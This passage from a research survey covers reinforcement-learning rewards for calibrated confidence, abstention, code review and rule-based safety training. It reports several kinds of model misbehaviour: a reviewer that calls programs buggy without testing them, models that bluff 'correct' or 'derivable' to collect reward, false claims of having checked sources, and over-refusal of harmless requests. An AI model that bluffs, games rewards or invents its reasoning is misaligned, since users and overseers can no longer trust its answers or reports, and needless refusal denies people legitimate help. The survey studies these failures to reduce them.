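An average calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The HotpotQA-trained RLCR model answered 91.3% of an easy commonsense test correctly, with a calibration error of 0.30. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it answered 12.1% correctly, with an error of 0.34. Because these accuracies are near the extremes, the errors must mostly reflect too little confidence on the easy test and too much on the hard one. The model trained with ordinary RL had a lower error on the commonsense test, 0.09, but only because it usually reports near-certainty,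 which suits easy questions.

Researchers disagree about whether training for calibration reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR made Qwen3-8B noticeably less accurate on AIME 2024 than ordinary GRPO did. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the updates that raise accuracy also raise confidence, so updates that lower confidence conflict with them. This result is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which identifies the best possible behaviour but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

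Their remedy lets the correctness reward change only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only the stated confidence. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests matched GRPO's and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. But when Damani and colleagues tried a similar separation on HotpotQA, it was as accurate as RLCR and worse calibrated. Other researchers later compared RLCR with ordinary RL across eight tests and found its accuracy within one percentage point at two model sizes, although the smaller model was again less accurate on AIME. Any loss of accuracy therefore seems small on most questions and larger on hard competition problems.

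### How GRPO can favour overconfidence

Damani and colleagues left out the GRPO step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show why this step is harmful when a model has to state probabilities. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using real experimental results and a logarithmic score. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy at predicting yes or no was about the same.

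A small example shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, scored with the Brier rule. If the event happens, 0.9 scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, 0.7 scores better by 0.32. Weighted by probability, these gaps are 0.056 and 0.096, so the accurate forecast wins on average. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the better forecast an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 in both cases. The 0.9 forecast then gets +1 70% of the time and −1 the other 30%, so training favours it.

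Bereket and Leskovec calculated the same kind of bias for larger groups under both scoring rules. This bias could also affect a calibration reward for question answering whenever the samples in a group give the same answer with different confidences.

### Letting the user set the risk

A stated probability lets each user decide how much risk to accept. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the user sets a threshold t and the model should answer only if its confidence is at least t. The team first put t in the prompt during training, with the matching penalty that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. The model's behaviour hardly changed with t, and it abstained too often even at t = 0.

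They then had the model state a confidence q and withheld the answer whenever q was below t. For each t, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld one 2t − 1, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a right answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one −q². This is the RLCR reward, so RLCR can be understood as averaging a three-valued reward over all thresholds.

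Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Its calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary RL, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). GPT-5, a much stronger model, had an accuracy of 68% and a calibration error of 0.16, but its confidence was a worse indicator of which answers were right. The improvement in calibration partly carried over to SimpleQA, where the smaller model's error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46. That is about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model's confidence is still a poor guide for users.

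He, He and colleagues (October 2026) got the first approach to work in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where the prompt gives the threshold and the model doesn't state its confidence. They blame the earlier failure mainly on GRPO's division, because few groups in their training runs contained all three rewards, and in the others the division cancelled out the size of the penalty. Without the division, strict thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty for an error is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 but only 0.11 at 0.1. The team therefore gradually scaled down all three rewards at strict thresholds, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. The division can't explain every earlier failure, though, because Mohamadi and colleagues had trained without it and their model still responded only weakly to the stated penalty.

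As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short, on average, of the strictest target of 0.9. The method allows finer control than the RLCR model that He and colleagues trained for comparison. That model stated its confidence only in tenths, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 would have had the same effect. However, a user who sets a threshold sees only an answer or a refusal, not how close the decision was.

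### What a confidence score leaves out

These methods train a model to state the probability that the checker will accept its answer. In one example from Damani and colleagues, the RLCR model was asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas and answered "French" with confidence 0.4. The answer key was "Lithuanian-born French", and the checker required an exact match. With such a strict checker, a calibrated model should report lower confidence even in answers that most readers would accept. Calibration also does not require sincerity, since a model that flatters users by repeating their suggestions can still state accurately how often those suggestions are right.

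The explanation that accompanies a confidence score can also be false. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with confidence 0.25, which was reasonably cautious. Its analysis justified the doubt by stating that the society's website and other reliable sources did not provide the information, but the model had not consulted any of them. The reward checked that the analysis was present but did not check its accuracy.

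Confidence in the final answer can also be well calibrated when confidence in the individual steps is not. Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for every step of a solution, and multiplied these to get the confidence in the final answer. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence at each step, the product is about 11%, which is appropriately low, but a reader who checks only the faulty step sees 80%. Using the lowest step's confidence instead of the product encourages the model to give its weakest step a low confidence. This improved calibration for individual steps, though their average error was still 0.26.

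An answer can mislead through what it selects and emphasises, even if every claim and number in it is accurate. Suppose a patient asks whether to take a drug, and the model replies with 95% confidence that it halves the risk of a stroke. The claim may be true and the confidence right. But if the risk falls only from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the drug often causes serious bleeding, the reply will probably mislead the patient about whether the drug is worth taking. A calibration reward would still give the reply nearly full marks, because it scores only the claim the model made, not what the model left out.

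## When a checked reward teaches a model to bluff

The rewards in the last two sections compare each answer with a key. In many tasks, though, a checker can confirm only some of the possible answers. Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample (an input on which the function fails), a program can run the function and confirm the failure. Tests can't confirm "correct", because the function may still fail on an untested input. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition program that had passed every official test. The paper's code-reviewing model found a loop whose number of steps was the square of the size of the largest group of matching entries. The model wrote an input that put all 200,000 entries into one group, and the program ran out of time.

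A reward for code review must give some credit for answering "correct". Otherwise, no answer would earn anything on a correct program, and the model would learn to call every program buggy. But a model also gets this credit when it says "correct" about a program whose bug the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) call this answer a bluff in *Honesty Is a Race* and ask when RL teaches a model to prefer it.

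### The threshold

In their setup, a bluff always earns b. The alternative is an attempt, in which the model calls the program buggy and gives a counterexample. This earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. If p is the share of attempts that work, an attempt earns pr on average, so it beats the bluff when

pr / b > 1

Suppose 70% of attempts work and "correct" earns a reward of 1. If a successful attempt earns r = 1.2, attempts average 0.84, less than the bluff, even though a successful one earns more. With r = 1.6, they average 1.12, more than the bluff.

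In groups that contain both bluffs and attempts, GRPO on average reinforces whichever has the higher expected reward. With four of each and r = 1.2, the expected average reward is 0.92, so a bluff has an expected advantage of +0.08 and an attempt −0.08. With r = 1.6, the average is 1.06, and the expected advantages are −0.06 for a bluff and +0.06 for an attempt. A modest change in r can therefore decide whether the model ends up mostly honest or almost always bluffing, even though the checker judges every counterexample correctly in both cases.

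The same comparison applies to abstention, where "I don't know" is the answer with the certain payoff. The threshold then reduces to Chow's rule.

The code experiments rewarded the answer "correct" without running any tests. This is a worst case, because it treats every buggy program as one whose bug the tests miss. If tests caught four bugs in five, a bluff would get a reward of 1 only a fifth of the time, or 0.2 on average, and r = 1.2 would be more than enough. The risk is greatest where developers can do little to check the unproved answer.

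### Seven tests of the threshold

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. The model had to say whether a goal follows from the facts and rules. A proof confirms "derivable", and a complete list of everything that follows confirms "underivable". A program can check both the proof and the list, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate a verdict of "correct" in code review.

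Honesty here is the share of buggy programs or underivable puzzles on which the model gives the right verdict. For abstention, it is the share of problems that the model answers, so collapse means falsely claiming ignorance. A run survives if honesty ends at 60% or more and collapses if it ends at 20% or less. The table gives the values of pr/b on either side of the change between collapse and survival, with p measured before RL. The "sharpened" models had an earlier round of RL that rewarded only valid proofs and lists, which raised p.

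| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapses at | Every run survives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-level proofs, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-level proofs, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
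| School mathematics with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Sharpening also moved the threshold in the expected direction. When the reward for a valid list was 1.39 times the reward for a bluff, the original model for three-level proofs survived in none of three runs, while the sharpened one survived in all three. In the mathematics task, the harshest penalty for errors led the model to answer "I don't know" on at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

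The evidence is limited in places. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for only 30 to 200 steps. Most entries in the last two columns come from a single run, and every code model used only one random seed. The code results are also inconclusive between 0.95 and 2.00, because runs at 1.25 were still recovering when training stopped.

The team also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which many implementations include. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold for two-level proofs to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. When every attempt in a group works, the rewards differ only by r − b, and dividing by that small spread produces large advantages. The division would therefore favour honesty here, although it distorted penalties and confidence scores in earlier sections. The team did not test this prediction.

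Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a similar boundary when the guaranteed reward is for behaviour they want. Their agent could try to solve a maze for a reward of 1 or walk to a nearby safe square for a smaller reward. With one standard RL algorithm, the agent stopped using the safe square when its reward was 0.1 and always went there when it was 0.3 or more. Useful behaviour appeared when the safe square's reward was lower than the agent's rate of solving mazes, which is the same comparison with r = 1.

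As a remedy, Arora and colleagues change the training objective. If the fallback is worth c, training maximises (1 − c) times the logarithm of the chance of success, plus c times the logarithm of the chance of avoiding an error. The logarithm keeps a strong push towards success even when success has become rare. On AIME problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback, this reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. They did not try it where the fallback is a bluff.

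### Improving before the attempts run out

The threshold uses the success rate before RL, but that rate can change during training. A checker rewards an attempt only if it is valid, so the model gets better at producing valid ones. If the success rate starts below the threshold, bluffs become more common while the remaining attempts improve, which is the race in the paper's title. If the success rate passes b/r while attempts are still common enough, training starts to favour attempts and honesty recovers.

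To isolate the effect of checking, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a reward they call a lottery. It gives each attempt a reward of r with probability equal to the starting value of p, whether or not the attempt is valid. Both give the same average reward at first, but under the lottery the model can't increase its average reward by improving.

On two-level proofs at pr/b = 0.95, honesty in the four checked runs fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at about 1% or less. The success rate in the checked runs rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which lifted pr/b to 1.06 or 1.07. The validity of training attempts rose by 12 points, of which about 11 came from better attempts and about 1 from attempting easier puzzles.

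Checked runs can survive only slightly below the threshold. At 0.93, one of two survived, and at 0.80 all of them collapsed. The team built a simulation of the race and recorded its predictions for three-level proofs at 0.92 before those runs had finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did, though the threshold alone predicts that too. The simulation's more distinctive prediction was that the checked runs would stay more honest than the lottery runs. They ended at 20–47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs.

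### The pull of correct programs

In runs just above the threshold, the model can also become less honest at first, because the training data include correct programs, on which answering "correct" always earns b. Training pushes the model towards saying "correct" on these programs, and this tendency carries over to buggy ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov work out the direction of a single GRPO step. To a first approximation, the model becomes more honest only if

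pr / b > 1 + κ

Here p gives most weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ (kappa) is the pull from the correct programs. In the code task,

κ = s × W(correct) / W(buggy)

Each W adds up how uncertain the model's verdicts are across that class of programs. A program adds the most when the two verdicts are equally likely and nothing when it always gets the same verdict. The coupling s is how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. The team measured it from the model's gradients. It would be 0 if the two classes were independent and 1 if an update moved both equally.

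For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and the ratio of the two weights was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b is above about 2.1. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, their weight shrinks and κ falls towards zero. The outcome then depends on the original threshold of 1, provided the model is still making attempts.

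The experiments fit this account. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coder identified fell from 66% before RL to 26% after ten steps and 0% after thirty, then rose to 39% by step 100. When the team removed the correct programs from training, the early fall disappeared and the coder identified 92% of buggy programs after ten steps. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

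### The cost of overpaying

Raising r can discourage bluffing, but the carry-over works in both directions. If the push to say "buggy" on buggy programs is strong enough, it outweighs the opposite push on correct ones. Based on the measured couplings, this happens above a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2 for both code models, only just above the point where the early fall disappears. This table shows the verdicts at the end of training. The test set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so the last column is overall accuracy.

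| Model and pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder before RL | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen coder, 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen coder, 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Qwen coder, 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi before RL | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi, 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Phi, 2.00 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi, 3.00 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

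At a ratio of 3, both models look more honest by the paper's main measure, which counts only buggy programs, but neither is more accurate overall than before RL. Even at a ratio of 2, overall accuracy rises by only about three points. A developer who tracked only the share of bugs found would choose the reward that produces the most false bug reports. On the logic puzzles, excess reward did little damage, because a valid proof of a derivable goal received a higher reward than an unproved claim, so the models kept judging such goals derivable.

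Larger models also learn to find bugs that aren't there. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs, rewarding them only for passing the unit tests. Every training program contained a bug. When the models were then asked to fix programs that were already correct, training had reduced the share they left unchanged from 30.6% to 19.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Adding a reward for editing only the lines that needed repair raised these shares to 48.0% and 45.8%, even though training still included no correct programs.

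Deng and colleagues found another way a model can earn reward by calling programs buggy without evidence. In a trial run, they rewarded their code reviewer only for giving the right verdict, and 85% of its training programs were faulty. The model almost stopped testing programs, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed at 56–58%.

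Their final reward gave only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program, 0.75 for an input that broke it, and 0.20 for smaller steps such as producing a legal input. A correct "accepted" verdict received the full 1. After this training, the reviewer's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 87.4% on 900 programs written for contest problems, a third of them correct.

Unlike the reward in the bluffing experiments, this one compared "accepted" with the result of the official tests, so a bluff earned nothing unless those tests had missed the bug. Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 when the model wrongly accepted a program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

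### Paying generously first

The race suggests a way to train at a low ratio without a collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model at a generous ratio, so that it became good at producing valid attempts and settled its verdicts on the other class. They then cut the ratio. Their rule is to make the cut only once the trained model's success rate puts it above the threshold at the new ratio.

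On two-level proofs, they trained a model at pr/b = 3 for 100 steps, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate p. By then p had risen to 0.866, so the effective ratio was 1.06. The model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep fall in honesty of models trained at 0.95 from the start. On three-level proofs, they set the payoff so that the original model's ratio was 0.92. Three runs from the sharpened model ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for the original.

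The check matters during the generous phase too. When the team used the lottery for that phase, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the same cut, the model's honesty fell to 29%, then recovered to 83% under the checker.

The schedule would be most useful for code, where a high ratio leads to false accusations and a low one leads to bluffing. But the team tested it only on the logic puzzles, starting from one generously trained model at each proof depth.

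### Whether the collapsed models are bluffing

A wrong verdict could be an honest mistake, so calling it a bluff requires some evidence that the model still distinguishes true cases from false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov looked for this evidence with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before RL to separate derivable from underivable puzzles, then used it unchanged on the trained models. This is a stricter test than fitting a new probe, which might have found some other trace of the answer.

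Ten collapsed models trained on two-level proofs had almost entirely stopped answering "underivable", yet they still represented the difference between derivable and underivable puzzles. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one, was 0.92–0.99, where 0.5 would be guessing.

However, the probe's scores had also shifted. With its original cutoff, it now classified 55–98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. The result therefore shows only that the information survived, not that the models believed one thing and said another. The team reported probe results only for the synthetic task, so some of the code models' wrong verdicts may reflect real failures to spot the bug.

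### Losing the habit of refusing

Ordinary RLVR can teach a related kind of unsupported answer without directly rewarding it. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition mathematics and tested them on problems that have no answer, for example because a necessary number is missing. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and on 8% after. The other models' refusal rates also fell.

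The training problems all had answers, so a refusal never earned a reward. The models learned to produce a number and kept doing so when the problem didn't determine one, probably because a habit rewarded on one class of problem spread to another, as it did in code review.

To fix this, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which they made by having another model, o3-mini, delete or blur key information in existing problems. A refusal earned a reward of 1 on these problems and 0 on the ordinary ones. The checker could score "I don't know" as correct because the team had made the problems unanswerable on purpose, although a manual review of a sample found that about 13% of the modifications had failed.

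With this mixture, the same Qwen model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It scored 85% on ordinary school mathematics, compared with 90% after standard RL, and 50% on a small set of competition problems, compared with 57%. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It learned to refuse reliably only when the mixture contained 30% unanswerable problems.

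The training also carried over to questions of fact. The Qwen model refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after standard RL. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual set. The result could therefore reflect either better recognition of unanswerable questions or a general reluctance to answer factual ones.

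A model can recognise that a problem lacks necessary information and still answer it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to check whether a model's chain of thought had identified missing information. After RL that included unanswerable problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. In the remaining cases, it typically filled in an assumption and gave a definite answer. The chain of thought in these cases gives more direct evidence of an unsupported claim than a probe can, because the model has written down the reason not to answer.

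To close this gap, Gu and colleagues made the model state whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it, and rewarded it for acting accordingly. The model then abstained nearly every time it detected missing information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continued after the model had settled whether information was missing (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). Models had typically noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. The new reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

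A model can often respond to an incomplete question more usefully than by refusing. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking for the missing premise and the next highest for giving an answer that depends on it. The model falls back on abstaining when no informative conditional answer is available. For a journey of 120 kilometres at an unstated speed, it could ask for the speed or reply that the time in hours is 120 divided by the speed in kilometres per hour. Either reply is honest about the missing speed and still helps the user reach an answer.

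## Rule-based rewards for refusing and complying

A model should sometimes withhold an answer it has. When a user asks for malware, the model may know how to write it and the request isn't missing any information, but a good answer could do harm. There is no answer key for which replies are acceptable. OpenAI broke that judgement into yes-or-no questions about the reply, had a language model answer them, and turned the answers into a reward.

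*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method in full. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sketches an earlier version, in which a GPT-4 classifier sorted each reply into categories such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4's launch, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

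### Two forerunners

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, to follow 23 short rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Human raters saw one rule at a time, tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those reports, then used RL to train Sparrow on its scores combined with an ordinary preference score. Raters got the finished model to break the rule in 8% of conversations.

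*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced the human raters with a model. The model compared two replies using one of 16 principles, many as general as asking which reply is less harmful. About 183,000 of these comparisons helped train a preference model, which supplied the reward. When RL went on too long, the chatbot became harsh with users or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

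Mu and colleagues combine specific rules, as in Sparrow, with a model as the judge. They argue that a principle such as "less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. They also put the judge's verdicts directly into the reward, without a preference model, because a preference model may not learn every rule from its examples.

### From a policy to a score

The method starts from a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories, which in the experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category a type of response. A "hard refusal" is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A "soft refusal", for users who talk about harming themselves, also acknowledges their distress and gently encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, is for ordinary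 requests and those that only resemble harmful ones, such as classifying a hateful text or explaining how to steal a base in baseball.

The researchers then wrote 21 propositions about replies, such as "contains judgmental language" or "contains a short apology". The grader, a language model fine-tuned only to be helpful, reads the request and the reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of answering "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the reply is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The total reward is

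R(total) = R(ordinary) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is one of these probabilities, for a proposition or a class, and each w is the weight on the corresponding φ. R(ordinary) comes from a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness.

### Four replies to one request

The example policy includes the request "give me a malware program in C++", which calls for a hard refusal. The table scores four possible replies, using only the class probabilities and assuming the grader is certain of each class. The rule scores are hand-picked weights that the team tried as an alternative to fitted ones. The ordinary scores are invented, and the program gets the highest because it does what the user asked.

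| Reply | Class | Rule score | Ordinary score | Total | Total with rule scores tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | Ideal | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 3.2 |
| The same, but citing a safety policy | Acceptable, with imperfect style | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Refusal that calls the request reprehensible | Unacceptable | −1/3 | 0.1 | −0.23 | −0.9 |
| The malware | Disallowed | −1 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −2.1 |

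With the original weights, the malware outranks the judgmental refusal, but tripling the rule scores corrects the order. A less certain grader would give less extreme scores. For example, if it gave the third reply a 90% chance of being unacceptable and a 10% chance of being ideal, the rule score would be −0.2.

Mu and colleagues let an optimiser find the weights. For every pair of replies in which one should outrank the other, the optimiser tries to reduce

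max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

This penalty disappears only when the better reply leads by at least one point. In the table, the malware and the judgmental refusal together incur a penalty of 1.13 at first. Even the two best replies, though correctly ordered, incur 0.73 because they are less than one point apart. After tripling, no pair incurs a penalty. The real procedure adjusts each weight separately, with 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for complying.

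A model wrote the example replies for this fitting. For each of about 6,700 prompts, it wrote an ideal reply, some flawed ones and, if the request was harmful, one with the disallowed content. About 300 prompts per response type would have been enough, and fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The hand-picked weights could make the model safer than the fitted ones, but they generally led to more over-refusal.

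### The human evaluation

The team compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another was also trained on safety data from human annotators, and the third used the rules. Researchers from the team then judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They decided that 283 of the requests should be answered and 70 should be refused.

| Training | Safe replies | Requests not over-refused | F1 |
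|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, 2ab / (a + b), which is high only when both are high. The rule-based model has the highest F1, but its lead depends on which requests the safety column covers. The column appears to include harmless requests as well as the 70 harmful ones, because the helpful-only model's reported standard error of 1.3 points is too small for a sample of 70. Harmless requests rarely produce unsafe replies. If nearly all the unsafe replies were to the harmful requests, the helpful-only model gave unsafe replies to about a third of these and the rule-based model to about one in seven. Using those rates, the rule-based model's F1 would be about 91, level with that of the model trained on human data.

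Public test sets also suggest a near tie. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the model trained on human data gave safe replies 99.8% of the time and the rule-based model 96.0%, compared with 69.3% for the helpful-only model. On XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words, like the question about killing a Linux process, the human-data model complied with 95.5% and the rule-based model with 99.5%. Combining the two results in the same way gives an F1 of 97.6 for human data and 97.7 for the rules. The rule-based model was clearly safer than the helpful-only model, but it was somewhat less safe than the human-data model and made fewer needless refusals. F1 treats safety and avoiding needless refusals as equally important, so a developer who worries more about supplying malware than about refusing a baseball question could reasonably prefer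 the human data.

The human-data model in the table is a corrected version of an earlier one that refused every harmless request in the test set. The annotators had rated refusals as good replies to harmful requests, but only a third of the harmless requests came with an example of a poor reply, so the reward model was trained on too few bad refusals. These safety comparisons made up just 1% of its data. The team fixed the problem by adding more bad refusals. A rule-based reward doesn't depend on this balance of examples, because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the model produces one. Adding the rules to the corrected human-data reward model reduced over-refusals by 16% in a smaller version of the chatbot.

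The main practical advantage was that the method needed little hand labelling. The researchers labelled only 518 replies, which they used to refine the grader's prompts. When they cut the human safety data to the same number, the resulting model was less safe and more likely to over-refuse than the rule-based one.

The method needs a capable grader. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44%, worse than a coin toss, for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. When the team trained the same chatbot with graders of different sizes, safety stayed roughly constant, but larger graders led to fewer over-refusals.

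### How much the rules say about harm

Part of the evaluation uses the same propositions and kind of grader as the training. On the team's internal prompts, the grader's yes-or-no answers determined whether a reply counted as unsafe or as an over-refusal. If the model had learned to exploit one of the grader's mistakes, this test could have missed it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that risk and also used outside classifiers. On the WildChat requests, Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified 95.2% of the rule-based model's replies as safe, close to the grader's 96.0%.

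The propositions also cover style and refusal much more than harm. Only one of the 21 is about whether a reply contains disallowed content. Others are about whether the reply apologises, refers to the model in the third person or mentions a policy. An ideal hard refusal was not allowed to contain anything beyond the brief refusal, so a model that also suggested a legitimate alternative would lose reward. This restriction is a choice about how the chatbot should behave and doesn't make the reply any less harmful. The rules also don't distinguish working malware from malware that would never run.

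Mu and colleagues take the policy as given, assuming that the relevant people have already agreed on what to refuse and how. The policy they use is simplified and leaves out many kinds of harm. If a policy is too strict, accurate grading trains the model to over-refuse consistently.

Sorting the requests can also introduce errors. An automatic classifier decided which response type each training prompt needed, and human labels agreed with it on only 85% of the prompts that it marked for compliance. On some of the others, the reward may have penalised refusals that people would have wanted. When the team changed the ratio of requests to refuse to requests to answer, the model became safer but over-refused more, or the reverse.

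### Safe-completion training

Sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse works poorly when the same information has both good and bad uses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the specifications of a circuit that ignites pyrotechnic material at a distance. o3 answered fully when the question sounded like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when they asked for the same information slightly more bluntly. It had been trained to judge a request by its apparent intent, which a user can easily disguise.

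For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to score the reply's content. One reward model gives a safety score s, from 0 for a serious breach of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with minor breaches in between. Another gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

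Suppose a full answer to the pyrotechnics question scores h = 1 and s = 0. Its reward is 0 because the two scores are multiplied. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, while one that points the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data might have h = 0.6 and s = 1 and earn 0.6. The 2024 rules for hard refusals would have counted those suggestions as a flaw. If the scores were added, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh a violation. Multiplying them prevents this when s is 0, but a reply with a minor violation can still earn more than a fully safe one. With h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, it would earn 0.63, slightly more than the refusal with suggestions.

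Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests in general, its safe replies scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which, much like the training reward, gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

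Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The safety gap was somewhat larger between the released models, at 90% for GPT-5 and 85% for o3, but those models also differ in many other ways.

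The remaining failures were also less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The grader did not see the content policy, so its ratings came closer to measuring harm than a test for policy violations does.

### Penalising harm and over-refusal together

Many later projects give separate credit for avoiding harm and for answering. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses rewards in the style of Mu and colleagues. A safe reply to a harmful request earns 1.5. For a merely sensitive request, safety earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1, so a safe answer earns three times as much as a needless refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) judges replies by different criteria depending on the type of request, as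 Zhang, Chen and colleagues did.

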